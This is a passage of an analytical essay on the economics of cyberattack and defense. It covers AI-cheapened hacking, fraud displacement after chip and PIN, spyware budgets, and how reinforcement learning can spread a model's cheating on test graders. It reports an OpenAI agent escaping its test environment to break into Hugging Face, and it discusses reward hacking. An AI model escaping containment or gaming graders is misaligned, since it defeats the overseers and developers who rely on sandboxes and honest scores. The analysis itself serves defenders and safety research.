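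A thousand programs with 10,000 users each have as many users in total as one program with 10 million. If each exploit takes $10 from each of 500 people, it brings in $5,000. Attacking all thousand programs would lose $95 million if each exploit cost $100,000, but would make $4 million if each cost $1,000. The dentists' program may be no less secure than before, but it is now worth attacking. Like the bank customer whose password was the dog's name, its users had been safe because attackers couldn't profit by going after them.

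Language models' mistakes don't protect the small targets much. If a model wrongly reports a flaw one time in ten, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value and moves on. The maintainers of curl, by contrast, had to spend time refuting false reports.

Competition among attackers may limit the damage somewhat. If 100 attackers run the same model on the same program, many of them will find the same flaw and have to share the victims. The formula has a fixed $g$, but $g$ would shrink for most of these attackers.

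### The price of a break-in

When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, language models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and the researchers expected the models to matter mainly in attacks on poorly defended targets. The models have improved greatly since then.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far models get in breaking into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a small, weakly defended one, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest network, which had stronger security and no planted way in. They did so without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

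*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that the models' public versions have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The $168 therefore leaves out the costs of reaching that starting point, being caught and turning access into money.

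GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Real attacks would succeed less often, but at $168 per attempt an attacker can afford many failures. If breaking into a company were worth $10,000 after all other costs, the attacker would break even by succeeding about once in 60 attempts. An active security team would have to stop more than 98% of such attempts to make them unprofitable, unless it also raised the cost of each one.

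An AI company can refuse dangerous requests or close an attacker's account, much as PayPal did with the denial-of-service sites. It loses that leverage if the attacker can download a good enough model. AISI has estimated that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests, although it warns that they may take longer to match the most recent jumps. Downloadable models can also be much cheaper. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI compared costs on individual tasks that both models in a pair solved reliably, and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $12.50 per task while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, cost 28 cents.

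The skill needed to attack a system is also falling. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model building on the progress another had made in attacking the same system, which saved time and money. If beginners can do this work, both the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one makes can grow.

### Many cheap attempts

The blogger lucavauda argues in *Failure got cheap* that when attempts are cheap, the attacker's problem changes from choosing the right target to affording enough attempts. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Finding it took a series of about 1,000 runs, which cost under $20,000 in total, or about $20 each.

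Herley's cautious attacker, who also paid $20 per attempt and succeeded once in 1,000 tries, had about a 60% chance of using up $10,000 before the first success. If the price falls to $2, the same money buys 5,000 attempts instead of 500, and the chance of running out before a success is under 1%:

$$(1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.61 \qquad (1 - 0.001)^{5000} \approx 0.007$$

A tenfold drop in price therefore turns a gamble that usually fails into one that almost always succeeds. Most small attackers who would once have gone broke now last long enough to profit.

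Defenders can offset cheaper attacks by adding layers. If an attack must pass three independent barriers and has a one in ten chance at each, it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A fourth such barrier lowers that to once in 10,000, which cancels a tenfold drop in the price of an attempt. If the attacker has no way through one of the barriers, extra attempts don't help.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. lucavauda points out that AI agents can learn from earlier failures and share what they learn, so the thousandth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. Adding barriers still helps, but the fourth may help less than the calculation suggests.

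### Defenders' costs also fall

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. AISI staff spent two weeks using AI models to look for configuration errors in a test version of their own research platform. They fixed several problems, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Software companies are doing this on a much larger scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that used such flaws. Each fix raises $F$ because attackers have to find another flaw, and the easy ones run out first.

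But somebody has to pay for the search and install the fixes. An attack that took $10 from each of the 10,000 users of the dentists' program would take $100,000 in total, while a $1,000 review would cost only 10 cents per user. No single user has much reason to organize the review, and the developer may not have the money or time. The owner of a program with millions of users can easily pay for one. AI may therefore make popular software safer and neglected software more dangerous.

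Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker's software can crash a company's systems with little harm to the attacker, but a defender whose software does so has caused the damage it was supposed to prevent.

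Investigating an attack can be far more expensive than making one. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used three million hours of computing on specialized chips to investigate, which outside experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. lucavauda compares a middle estimate of $7 million with the $20,000 spent searching OpenBSD and gets a ratio of 350 to 1. The two events are unrelated, so the ratio doesn't mean much, and few companies would investigate so thoroughly. But most of the agent's 17,600 actions led nowhere, and investigators had to pick out the few that mattered. Failed attempts that cost the attacker little still give the defender more to search through.

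### Whether cheaper attacks have done more harm

Loss figures would be the best evidence, but those for AI-assisted fraud are poor. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites more than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models, and an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analyzed. If most phishing does involve AI, the loss figure is almost certainly far too low, because it counts only cases that someone reported and linked to AI, and victims rarely know whether a person or a program wrote the email. The figure also comes with no earlier total for comparison.

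Counts of attacks are also hard to interpret. In late September and early November 2026, British officials saw no rise in attacks comparable to the rise in flaws that companies were fixing. On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC blamed freely available hacking tools combined with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were using weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

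These reports don't necessarily conflict. AI-assisted attacks can multiply without an equal rise in total attacks if attackers who would have struck anyway are switching to AI. Losses also need not rise in proportion to attacks if thieves are still competing for the same few money mules. If the economic argument is right, the clearest change should be in who gets attacked, with a growing share of losses falling on small businesses, little-known software and people with ordinary bank balances.

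## Where attackers go when one route stops paying

When a defense makes one kind of fraud unprofitable, fraudsters can give up crime or switch to another victim or method. Criminologists call this switch *displacement*, and it can undo some or all of what the defense achieved.

When Britain began requiring steering locks on new cars in 1971, car thieves stole more old ones, as Mayhew and colleagues reported for the British government in *Crime as Opportunity* (1976). West Germany had required the locks on all cars, and car theft there fell by more than half.

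When a scheme becomes unprofitable, an attacker's next move depends on their best alternative, which for a spammer might be ransomware or a job as a programmer. It is hard to observe whether attackers leave crime. Seven denial-of-service sites closed after PayPal began freezing accounts, but nobody recorded what their owners did next.

### The iterated weakest link

The security economists Böhme and Moore (2010) modeled displacement between methods in what they call the *iterated weakest link*. A defender has something valuable that an attacker could reach by several routes, and can pay to block each one. The defender knows the price of each defense but can only guess what each route would cost the attacker, who knows exactly. The game runs in rounds:

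1. The defender decides which routes to block, if any.
2. The attacker uses the cheapest open route, provided that it brings in more than it costs.
3. The defender sees which route the attacker used and can block it before the next round.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster can steal $10,000 a month from a company by any of four routes. The company blocks each route after the fraudster has used it.

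| Month | Cheapest open route costs the fraudster | Fraudster's profit | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $12,000 | No attack, since it would lose $2,000 | $0 |

The fraudster stops in the fourth month, so the company never has to block the last route. Until then, the company loses $10,000 a month however many routes it has blocked. After two months, the defenses have cut the fraudster's profit from $8,000 to $2,000, but someone looking only at the company's losses would miss this. A fraudster who could make $3,000 a month some other way would have quit by then, so the company would have needed only two defenses.

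Suppose each defense costs $40,000. If the company waits to see each attack before blocking that route, it spends $120,000 on three defenses and loses $30,000 to fraud, or $150,000 in total. Blocking all four routes at the start would cost $160,000. Waiting saves only $10,000 here, but the saving grows with the number of routes that no fraudster would bother to use. With six more such routes, blocking everything would cost $400,000, while waiting would still cost $150,000. If the company knew the fraudster's costs, it could block the three routes that are cheapest for the fraudster right away, for $120,000.

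Böhme and Moore work through a larger case with 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, and the defender expects each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who is certain of these figures blocks the 11 cheapest attacks. The next would cost the attacker $26,000, which is more than a success would bring in if the attacker gains what the defender loses. The table shows what happens as the true costs stray further from the defender's estimates.

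| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses, if the defender can choose only once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defenses, if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A very uncertain defender who can choose defenses only once gives up, because any affordable set would probably leave a cheap route open. A defender who can add more later starts with a few and adds others where attacks show they are needed. At an uncertainty of 1, waiting lets more attacks through but raises the return on security spending from 31% to 53%, because the defender wastes less on routes that nobody would have used.

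Waiting works here partly because each attack destroys only 2.5% of an asset worth $1 million, so the defender can learn from an attack without losing much. The model also counts only the defender's own losses, and Böhme and Moore note that waiting can save a defender money while other people bear the harm.

### Chip and PIN

The main example is British payment cards. Shoppers used to sign for purchases, so a criminal could copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card and forge the signature. In the mid-2000s, British banks added a chip, which is much harder to copy than a stripe, and replaced the signature with a PIN.

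The cards kept their stripes so that people could use them abroad. Criminals copied the stripes, stole the PINs and withdrew cash in countries whose machines didn't check for a chip. Others used stolen card numbers to buy things online or by phone, where nobody asked for the chip or the PIN. APACS, then the trade body for British payments, recorded these losses:

| Fraud on British cards | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
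|---|---|---|---|
| In British shops | £219 million | £72 million | £99 million |
| Abroad | £93 million | £117 million | £230 million |
| Remote purchases (online, phone and mail) | £151 million | £213 million | £328 million |
| All card fraud | £505 million | £427 million | £610 million |

The rows overlap because a remote purchase from a foreign shop counts in two of them. Fraud in shops fell by two-thirds in two years, and total losses also fell. But by 2008, losses abroad and losses from remote purchases had both more than doubled, and the total was 21% higher than in 2004. According to Böhme and Moore, the banks had correctly expected less fraud with lost and stolen cards, but hadn't foreseen how quickly criminals would change their methods.

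Remote fraud would have grown somewhat anyway, because people were buying much more online. Fraud abroad is better evidence of displacement, since criminals were copying the same cards and using the copies where the old method still worked.

Criminals gradually lost that route too as other countries adopted chips. Losses from counterfeit British cards fell from about £170 million in 2008 to £4.7 million in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the industry's current trade body, which attributes the fall to chip cards in Britain and their spread abroad.

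### Fraud in Britain now

Remote purchases made up £423.5 million of the £594.9 million lost to British card fraud in 2025, or 71%. By then, banks had also begun requiring customers to confirm riskier online purchases with a one-time passcode or in their banking app. Losses from remote purchases fell from £412.5 million in 2021 to £360.5 million in 2023, then rose again. The consumer group Which? says the checks "briefly deterred" card fraudsters. Criminals learned to trick customers into revealing their passcodes, which they use to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet.

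The checks may still have made card fraud less profitable. From 2016 to 2025, cases of remote purchase fraud rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, while the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. Criminals had to misuse more than twice as many cards to steal slightly less money. If each card takes some effort, they now earn less for their work. But banks lose almost as much as before and have far more cases to handle.

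Other criminals persuade people to send the money themselves, which the industry calls authorized fraud. Losses from it rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorized fraud, which includes card fraud, fell 5% to £703.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that the trend continued in the first half of 2026. Authorized losses rose 22% to £316 million, while unauthorized losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, with 17% fewer cases.

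Methods have shifted within authorized fraud as well. In some scams, a criminal poses as the victim's bank, boss or lawyer to divert a payment meant for someone else. Banks can catch some of these by checking whether the name matches the account, and such scams fell from more than half of authorized fraud losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the victim means to pay the criminal for an investment or holiday rental that doesn't exist, so a name check doesn't catch the fraud. Losses from these rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

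Displacement could explain some of this shift, but not easily all of it. Between 2024 and 2025, losses from unauthorized fraud fell by £41 million and losses from diverted payments by about £21 million. Losses from scams in which victims knowingly pay the criminal rose by about £113 million, nearly twice the two falls combined. Either criminals who switched earned much more than before, or much of the increase came from somewhere else. Victims can also take years to realize that an investment was fake, so some of the losses in the 2025 figures come from older scams.

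Displacement can also make the harm worse. The average remote purchase fraud took £132, and banks refund the victim in almost all cases. The average investment scam took about £14,900, and victims got back 48% of their losses. A criminal who moved from stolen cards to fake investments would take more than a hundred times as much from each victim.

### Whether displacement cancels the gain

Criminologists have studied displacement, where crime shifts instead of stopping, mostly in offline crimes such as burglary and car theft. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. Of the 574 checks for displacement in those evaluations, 26% found some. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't cover, an effect called *diffusion of benefits*.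 One likely reason is that offenders don't know exactly where a measure ends, so they avoid the streets around it too.

Researchers can compare displacement with the gain by dividing the change in crime nearby by the change in the protected area, measuring both against a comparison area without the new defense:

$$q = \frac{\Delta_{\text{nearby}}}{\Delta_{\text{protected}}}$$

If burglaries fall by 40 in the protected streets and rise by 10 nearby, $q$ is −0.25, and displacement has canceled a quarter of the gain. A value of −1 means displacement has canceled the whole gain. If $q$ is positive, burglaries fell in the nearby streets too. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data for an overall comparison of this kind, and where crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the gain in the protected area.

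The same calculation gives a much worse result for chip and PIN. From 2004 to 2008, fraud in British shops fell by £120 million while all other card fraud rose by £225 million, so $q$ is about −1.9. But there is no comparison group, so extra fraud that came from the growth of online shopping is counted as displacement. The result also depends on the end year. APACS's successor put total card losses at £341 million in 2011, well below the 2004 level, and they were back up to £618 million by 2016. Losses then fell relative to spending, from 8.4p per £100 in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025.

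The reviews of offline crime may also be too optimistic a guide to online crime. A burglar who avoids one street has to travel to another and get to know it, while a spammer can message people abroad as easily as people at home. The researchers could also find displacement only where they looked for it, so they would have counted a burglar who took up online fraud as a success.

### Attackers who avoid new work

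Changing methods takes effort, and attackers often put it off. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, analyzed the security company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. They took pairs of attacks on the same software on the same computer and checked whether both used the same flaw. For more than two years after the first attack, reusing the old flaw was more common than using a new one. Attackers took three to four years to switch completely.

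Their explanation is that a new exploit is worth only the money it adds to what the old one already earns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old exploit still works on 600,000 computers and a new one would work on those plus another 100,000. At 5 cents per computer, the new exploit adds $5,000. If it costs $20,000 to build, the attacker keeps using the old one. Once owners have fixed the old flaw on all but 200,000 computers, the new exploit adds 500,000 computers worth $25,000, so the attacker builds it.

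One apparent exception fits the explanation. Attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, although Allodi and colleagues expected one to be enough. The second exploit's code was almost a copy of the first, so adding it took almost no work. If AI makes every new exploit that easy to write, attackers will have much less reason to keep using old ones.

Prices in criminal markets also seem to affect which exploits attackers use. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) describes infiltrating a Russian market that sold 38 packages of exploits for $100 to $8,000. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that attackers used it on a large scale halved. An exploit with an even chance of large-scale use would have a one in three chance at twice the price. This is a correlation from one market, and expensive exploits tended to be newer, so price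 may not be the whole reason.

Allodi also cites a finding that 10% of flaws accounted for 90% of attacks on ordinary internet users, so fixing a few flaws first can prevent many attacks. But the records mostly cover attackers whose old exploits still worked because many people hadn't installed the fixes, so they don't show how long attackers take to move when a defense forces them to. British card criminals had shifted much of their fraud within about two years of chip and PIN.

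### What the attacker would do instead

A defense deters a spammer when it makes spam pay less than the spammer's other options. As in Becker's model, the same defense can therefore drive out a spammer who could get a good job and fail to stop one who couldn't.

A change in attackers' other ways to earn money can also look like a success or failure of the defense. If ransomware becomes more lucrative, some spammers will switch to it and the volume of spam will fall, even if the filters haven't improved. Spam may rise if programmers lose their jobs, even with the same filters in place. Defenders can also draw attackers away by improving the alternatives. A company that pays for reports of security flaws gives people who can find them a legal way to earn money from that skill.

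An attacker with nothing else worth doing will continue as long as the attack makes any profit. Defenses that send spammers elsewhere may not deter someone who wants something only one target has, or an AI system with a similarly narrow aim.

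## Attackers who do not need a profit, and the losses defenders accept

The researchers who worked out the economics of online crime also named the attackers they were leaving out. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, assume that thieves don't stage attacks they expect to lose money on, and they contrast thieves with terrorists. Their main example is a thief who finds a flaw in a program that many organizations use, and robs them one after another until someone discovers the flaw and fixes it. The exploit is then worth

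$$E = \frac{(1-p_f)\,\ell - p_c F}{p_d}$$

where $\ell$ is the loot from a successful theft, $p_f$ the chance that an attempt fails, $p_c$ the chance of conviction, $F$ the penalty, and $p_d$ the chance that an attempt gives the flaw away.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in five attempts succeed and bring in $10,000 each, and that every attempt carries a 1% chance of a $200,000 penalty and a 5% chance of exposing the flaw. Each attempt is worth $6,000 on average, and the thief gets about 20 attempts before the flaw is exposed, so the exploit is worth about $120,000. If defenders double the chance of exposure, the thief gets about ten attempts, worth $60,000. If the flaw costs $100,000 to find, the thief would now lose money on average by looking for it.

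Schechter and Smith point out that terrorists gain from the damage itself and tend to believe they have less to lose if caught. The fall from $120,000 to $60,000 does not matter to them, but better detection still halves the number of attacks they get out of each flaw. A group with $1 million would not be deterred, but it could buy ten such flaws and attack about 100 times instead of 200.

Herley also limits his argument to crime for money. He keeps the old rule, that a defender must block every possible attack, for "sufficiently motivated" attackers and for places that need very high security. He adds that attackers who don't want money can skip cashing out, the step that defeats most thieves. Catching money mules therefore doesn't stop them. Intruders once spent several hours getting into the Twitter and iTunes accounts of the journalist Matt Honan, then wiped several of his devices, though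 Herley thinks they would have had great trouble making money from this.

Singh and colleagues protect small devices with puzzles and delays, but they exclude state attackers with unlimited budgets and attacks that work on the first try. Their delay slows password guessing because it applies to every guess, but an attacker with a working exploit may face it only once. They expect politically motivated hackers to accept the extra cost, so the delay only gives defenders more time to notice them. They estimate that one of their harder puzzles would cost a state using 100 hijacked computers about a tenth of a cent.

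### An influence campaign with almost no audience

Spamouflage, which Google calls DRAGONBRIDGE, is a network of fake accounts, linked to China, that mixes junk content with political messages. *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024) reports that Google disabled more than 57,000 of the network's YouTube channels in 2023. Four in five had no subscribers, and almost all of the network's viewers and commenters were its own accounts. A spammer selling pills would have quit with those results, but Spamouflage kept going. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2026) describes accounts linked to it that posed as American voters before the November midterm elections. Most of the engagement again came from inside the network.

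OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to polish status reports on influence operations. According to the reports, 300 people worked on these operations in one province, and other provinces had similar teams. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them drew over 300 shares or comments.

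The same user asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The YouTube videos OpenAI's investigators found had fewer than ten views each. OpenAI could not verify everything in the reports, and officials who report on their own work have reason to exaggerate. But some details matched posts its investigators found online.

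The people who pay for a campaign like this don't need it to bring in revenue. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another Chinese campaign, whose operators probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. Such a company may well make a profit, but the money comes from its clients, so platforms can't make the work unprofitable by keeping the audience small unless the clients notice and care.

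Audience size is also a poor measure of the harm. In *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026), Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill says the network has "no chance" of tipping a real political conversation but is better at harassing Chinese people abroad into silence. A threatening message can work even if only its target reads it. According to the status reports, some dissidents had posted less or given up, and operators had provoked one, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm why.

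The platforms' defenses did affect how the network operated. New accounts rarely attracted readers, so operators turned to old ones. Graphika found them using a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers, which they had bought, hijacked or otherwise acquired. An account with that many followers is harder to get than a batch of new ones, and a team of a few hundred people can manage only a limited number of accounts.

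### A government that bought spyware

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator complete access to a phone, including the messages, photos and microphone. NSO sells it to governments as a tool against criminals and terrorists. Associated Press' *Poland's prosecutor general says previous government used spyware against hundreds of people* (2024) reports that three agencies in Poland used it on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The minister in charge of the security services said that some uses, in terrorism and counterintelligence cases, were justified, but too many were not. Jarosław Kaczyński, who led the governing party at the time, said that the use was legal and 99% of it was against criminals.

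Some of the targets are hard to explain by a criminal investigation, let alone by profit. According to prosecutors' findings reported in Wirtualna Polska's *Inwigilacja Pegasusem rodziny Tuska. Śledczy ujawniają kulisy operacji* (2026), they included the wife and daughter of Donald Tusk, who at the time opposed the governing party and headed the European Council, and who is now prime minister.

The agencies had a budget, though. The Record's *Former Polish official indicted over spyware purchase* puts the purchase money at $6.9 million, taken from a fund meant for crime victims, or about $12,000 for each of the 578 people. The true figure may be higher, because PAP's *Justice ministry reveals documents on spyware scandal in Poland* says the transfer helped finance the purchase. A fraudster could not profitably spend $12,000 to get into an ordinary person's bank account.

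NSO also limited how many phones a customer could watch at a time. In court testimony reported by The Jerusalem Post, an NSO executive said the standard price for European governments from 2018 to 2020 was $7 million for hacking 15 devices at a time, plus $1 million or $2 million to reach phones abroad. A customer on those terms who watched each phone for a month could watch 180 phones a year. Poland's contract may have been different, but it targeted a similar number in its busiest year, 162 people in 2021, according to The Record's *Over 500 people targeted by Pegasus spyware in Poland, officials say*.

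### What a higher price does to a fixed budget

A thief who makes $10,000 from each victim stops altogether once an attack costs more than $10,000. An agency with a budget $B$ and a cost $c$ per target can afford

$$n = \frac{B}{c}$$

targets, and that number shrinks gradually as $c$ rises. If each Polish target had cost $24,000 instead of $12,000, the same money would have covered about 290 people. To bring the number to zero, defenders would have had to make a single target cost more than $6.9 million.

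The agency would presumably drop the people it cared least about first, so higher costs protect those people and do least for the ones it most wants to target. A cheaper target is also a poor substitute for the person it wants, so displacement, a nuisance for defenders in fraud, is less likely to spare anyone here. The budget can also grow, as it did when the Polish agency found extra money in a fund for crime victims.

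Some attackers who don't need a profit depend on a supplier who does. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and The Record reports that the company defaulted on $500 million of debt afterward. Poland's government lost its license because of the unjustified uses, according to the same minister. Defenders can therefore sometimes put economic pressure on an attacker's supplier when that pressure wouldn't work on the attacker. This works less well against states that employ their own hackers.

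### Losses that defenders budget for

Cost-based defense also leaves theft profitable for some ordinary thieves, and defenders accept the *residual loss*, the harm that continues after defense. In Britain, that includes the card fraud that chips and passcodes haven't stopped. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's 2011 cap on what large banks could collect from a shop for a debit card payment was 21 cents plus 0.05% of the amount, with the 0.05% included to allow for fraud losses.

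A shop that refused every suspicious order would lose money. Suppose an online shop sells an item for $100 that costs it $80. If the card turns out to be stolen, the shop loses the $80 item. If it turns away an honest customer, it loses a $20 profit. With a profit of $m$ on a good order and a loss of $L$ on a bad one, it should accept an order whenever the chance of fraud is below

$$p < \frac{m}{m + L}$$

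which here is 20%. A hundred orders that each carry a 10% risk would earn the shop $1,800 from 90 honest customers and cost it $800 in stolen goods. The condition has the same form as Herley's rule for which people a scammer should attack, with the shop now deciding whom to trust.

That calculation leaves out the cardholders, who have to dispute the charges, and the banks that process them. Card networks therefore set their own limits. Under a threshold that Visa scheduled for April 2026, an online shop in North America or Europe counts as excessive if fraud reports and disputes reach 1,500 a month and 1.5% of its card payments. The shop in the example would exceed that limit if it took many orders with a 10% risk, even though each one is profitable on average. But a large shop can stay within Visa's rules even if 1% of its payments lead to fraud reports or disputes every month.

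Mail providers tolerate some unwanted mail too. Google's rules for bulk senders took effect in February 2024 and apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google tells these senders to keep the share of messages that people report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. A company that sends a million emails a day could have 900 people report it every day and still meet the target. No sender could meet a target of zero, because some people report newsletters they signed up for.

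The complaint rate also understates how much mail is unwanted. Most people who dislike a message delete it without reporting it, and Google counts only the messages that reached an inbox, so a sender whose mail mostly lands in the spam folder can have a low rate. The rate still works well enough as a limit because a single unwanted email does very little harm.

### The average loss and the worst single attack

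Say 100 attackers try independently, and a defense stops each with 95% probability. On average five get through. If each of them would steal $1,000, the defense cuts the expected loss from $100,000 to $5,000, a 95% reduction. The chance that at least one gets through is still

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

If one success is enough to destroy something irreplaceable, the same defense has achieved almost nothing. The number of attackers makes an enormous difference to this second figure:

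| Independent attackers | Average successes if the defense stops 95% | Chance of at least one | Average successes if the defense stops 99.9% | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | nearly 100% | 1 | 63% |

To keep the chance that any of 100 attackers succeeds below 1%, a defense has to stop each one about 99.99% of the time.

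Average loss is the right measure for card fraud because banks handle many small cases and can recover from a bad week. When a single successful attack would do harm that nobody can undo or absorb, the right measure is the chance of at least one success. Examples are the release of a dangerous pathogen and, in the view of many AI safety researchers, the loss of control over a very capable AI system. Blocking 99 such attacks doesn't make up for missing one, and defenders can't wait until after an attack to learn which route to block.

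The 99.4% figure assumes that the attackers succeed or fail independently. If all 100 used the same exploit, they might all fail 95% of the time and all succeed the other 5%. The average would still be five successes, but the chance of at least one would be only 5%. Small losses would be worse in this case, because they would arrive all at once. Schechter and Smith warn insurers that an automated attack on a widely used program could bring in many claims at the same time.

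Raising costs can also lower the chance of a disaster by reducing the number of attackers. If higher costs drove away 95 of the 100 attackers and the defense still stopped each remaining attacker 95% of the time, the chance of at least one success would fall to 23%. But the five who stayed would probably be those with the most money or the least interest in profit. If the defense stopped each of them only half the time, the chance would be 97%.

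Defenders can sometimes make the harm reversible instead. Schechter and Smith recommend frequent, secure backups against extortion, tampering with records and terrorist attacks. A company with a good backup may lose only a few days' work if its files are destroyed, a loss it can budget for. But a backup can't undo the exposure of private messages, so it would not have helped the people whose phones Pegasus broke into. To protect information like that, defenders have to keep attackers out or store less of it.

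## Whether costs deter AI training and models that cheat

A spy agency that hacks dissidents doesn't need to make a profit, but it has a budget, and officials choose its targets. Nobody makes such choices within the process that trains an AI model. Software runs the model on many tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more common. If some of the high scores come from cheating, it becomes more common too.

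Both the training process and the model it produces can exploit a flawed score, but a measure that limits one may have little effect on the other. Training keeps adjusting the model toward higher scores for as long as the developer runs it, while the trained model works on whatever tasks people give it, usually without further adjustment.

### How training strengthens a cheat

Developers train models on scored tasks with a method called *reinforcement learning*. For a model that writes programs, it goes roughly like this:

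1. The model writes several programs for the same task. There is some randomness in what it writes, so the programs differ.
2. A grader, often a set of automatic tests, scores each program.
3. The training software adjusts the numbers inside the model to make programs that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.
4. The software repeats this with other tasks.

These steps don't depend on how a program earned its score. One program might sort any list correctly, while another recognizes the three lists in the tests and prints the expected answers. If both pass, training makes the model more likely to write programs like either one. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from converging on unintended solutions like the second program.

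As an invented example, suppose a model cheats once in 100,000 attempts, and each successful cheat doubles its odds of cheating again. The first success takes 100,000 attempts on average, the second another 50,000 and the third 25,000. After 17 successes, which take about 200,000 attempts in total, the model cheats more than half the time. Half of those attempts come before the first success. Real training is messier, and other adjustments may outweigh the first few successes. Still, a developer gains a lot by preventing the first successful cheat.

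### A budget but no profit to protect

In Herley's model, an attacker who can't tell viable targets from others needs viable ones to be common enough to cover the cost of failed attacks. Training doesn't need cheats to be common, because an attempt that doesn't find one is still an ordinary attempt at the task, which the developer wanted anyway. The developer pays for the computing and would pay about the same if the model never cheated. The training process has no money of its own to lose, and it doesn't stop because attempts fail to find a cheat.

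It can run out of attempts, though. If an exploit turns up once in 100,000 attempts, it will turn up about ten times in a million, even before training makes it more common. If the developer makes it 100 times harder to find, the chance that it turns up at all in a million attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

Raising the difficulty therefore helps within a fixed budget, but a bigger budget cancels it:

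| Attempts in training | Chance of finding an exploit that turns up once in 100,000 attempts | Chance if it is 100 times harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | nearly 100% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 100 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A developer also has to worry about more than one exploit. If a set of tasks contains 30 independent exploits that each have a 9.5% chance of turning up, the chance of at least one is 95%. The rates also change, because a model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at finding flaws in tests.

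### Honest work as the outside option

In training, the model's honest work is something like an outside option. A cheat spreads only if it scores better on average than honest attempts at the same task. This resembles Becker's condition, with a score in place of money.

Say an undetected cheat scores 1, a detected one scores $-F$, the grader detects a fraction $q$ of cheats, and honest work averages $h$. Cheating stops paying when

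$$q > \frac{1-h}{1+F}$$

The table shows how much cheating the grader has to detect. The numbers are an illustration, since real scoring rules vary.

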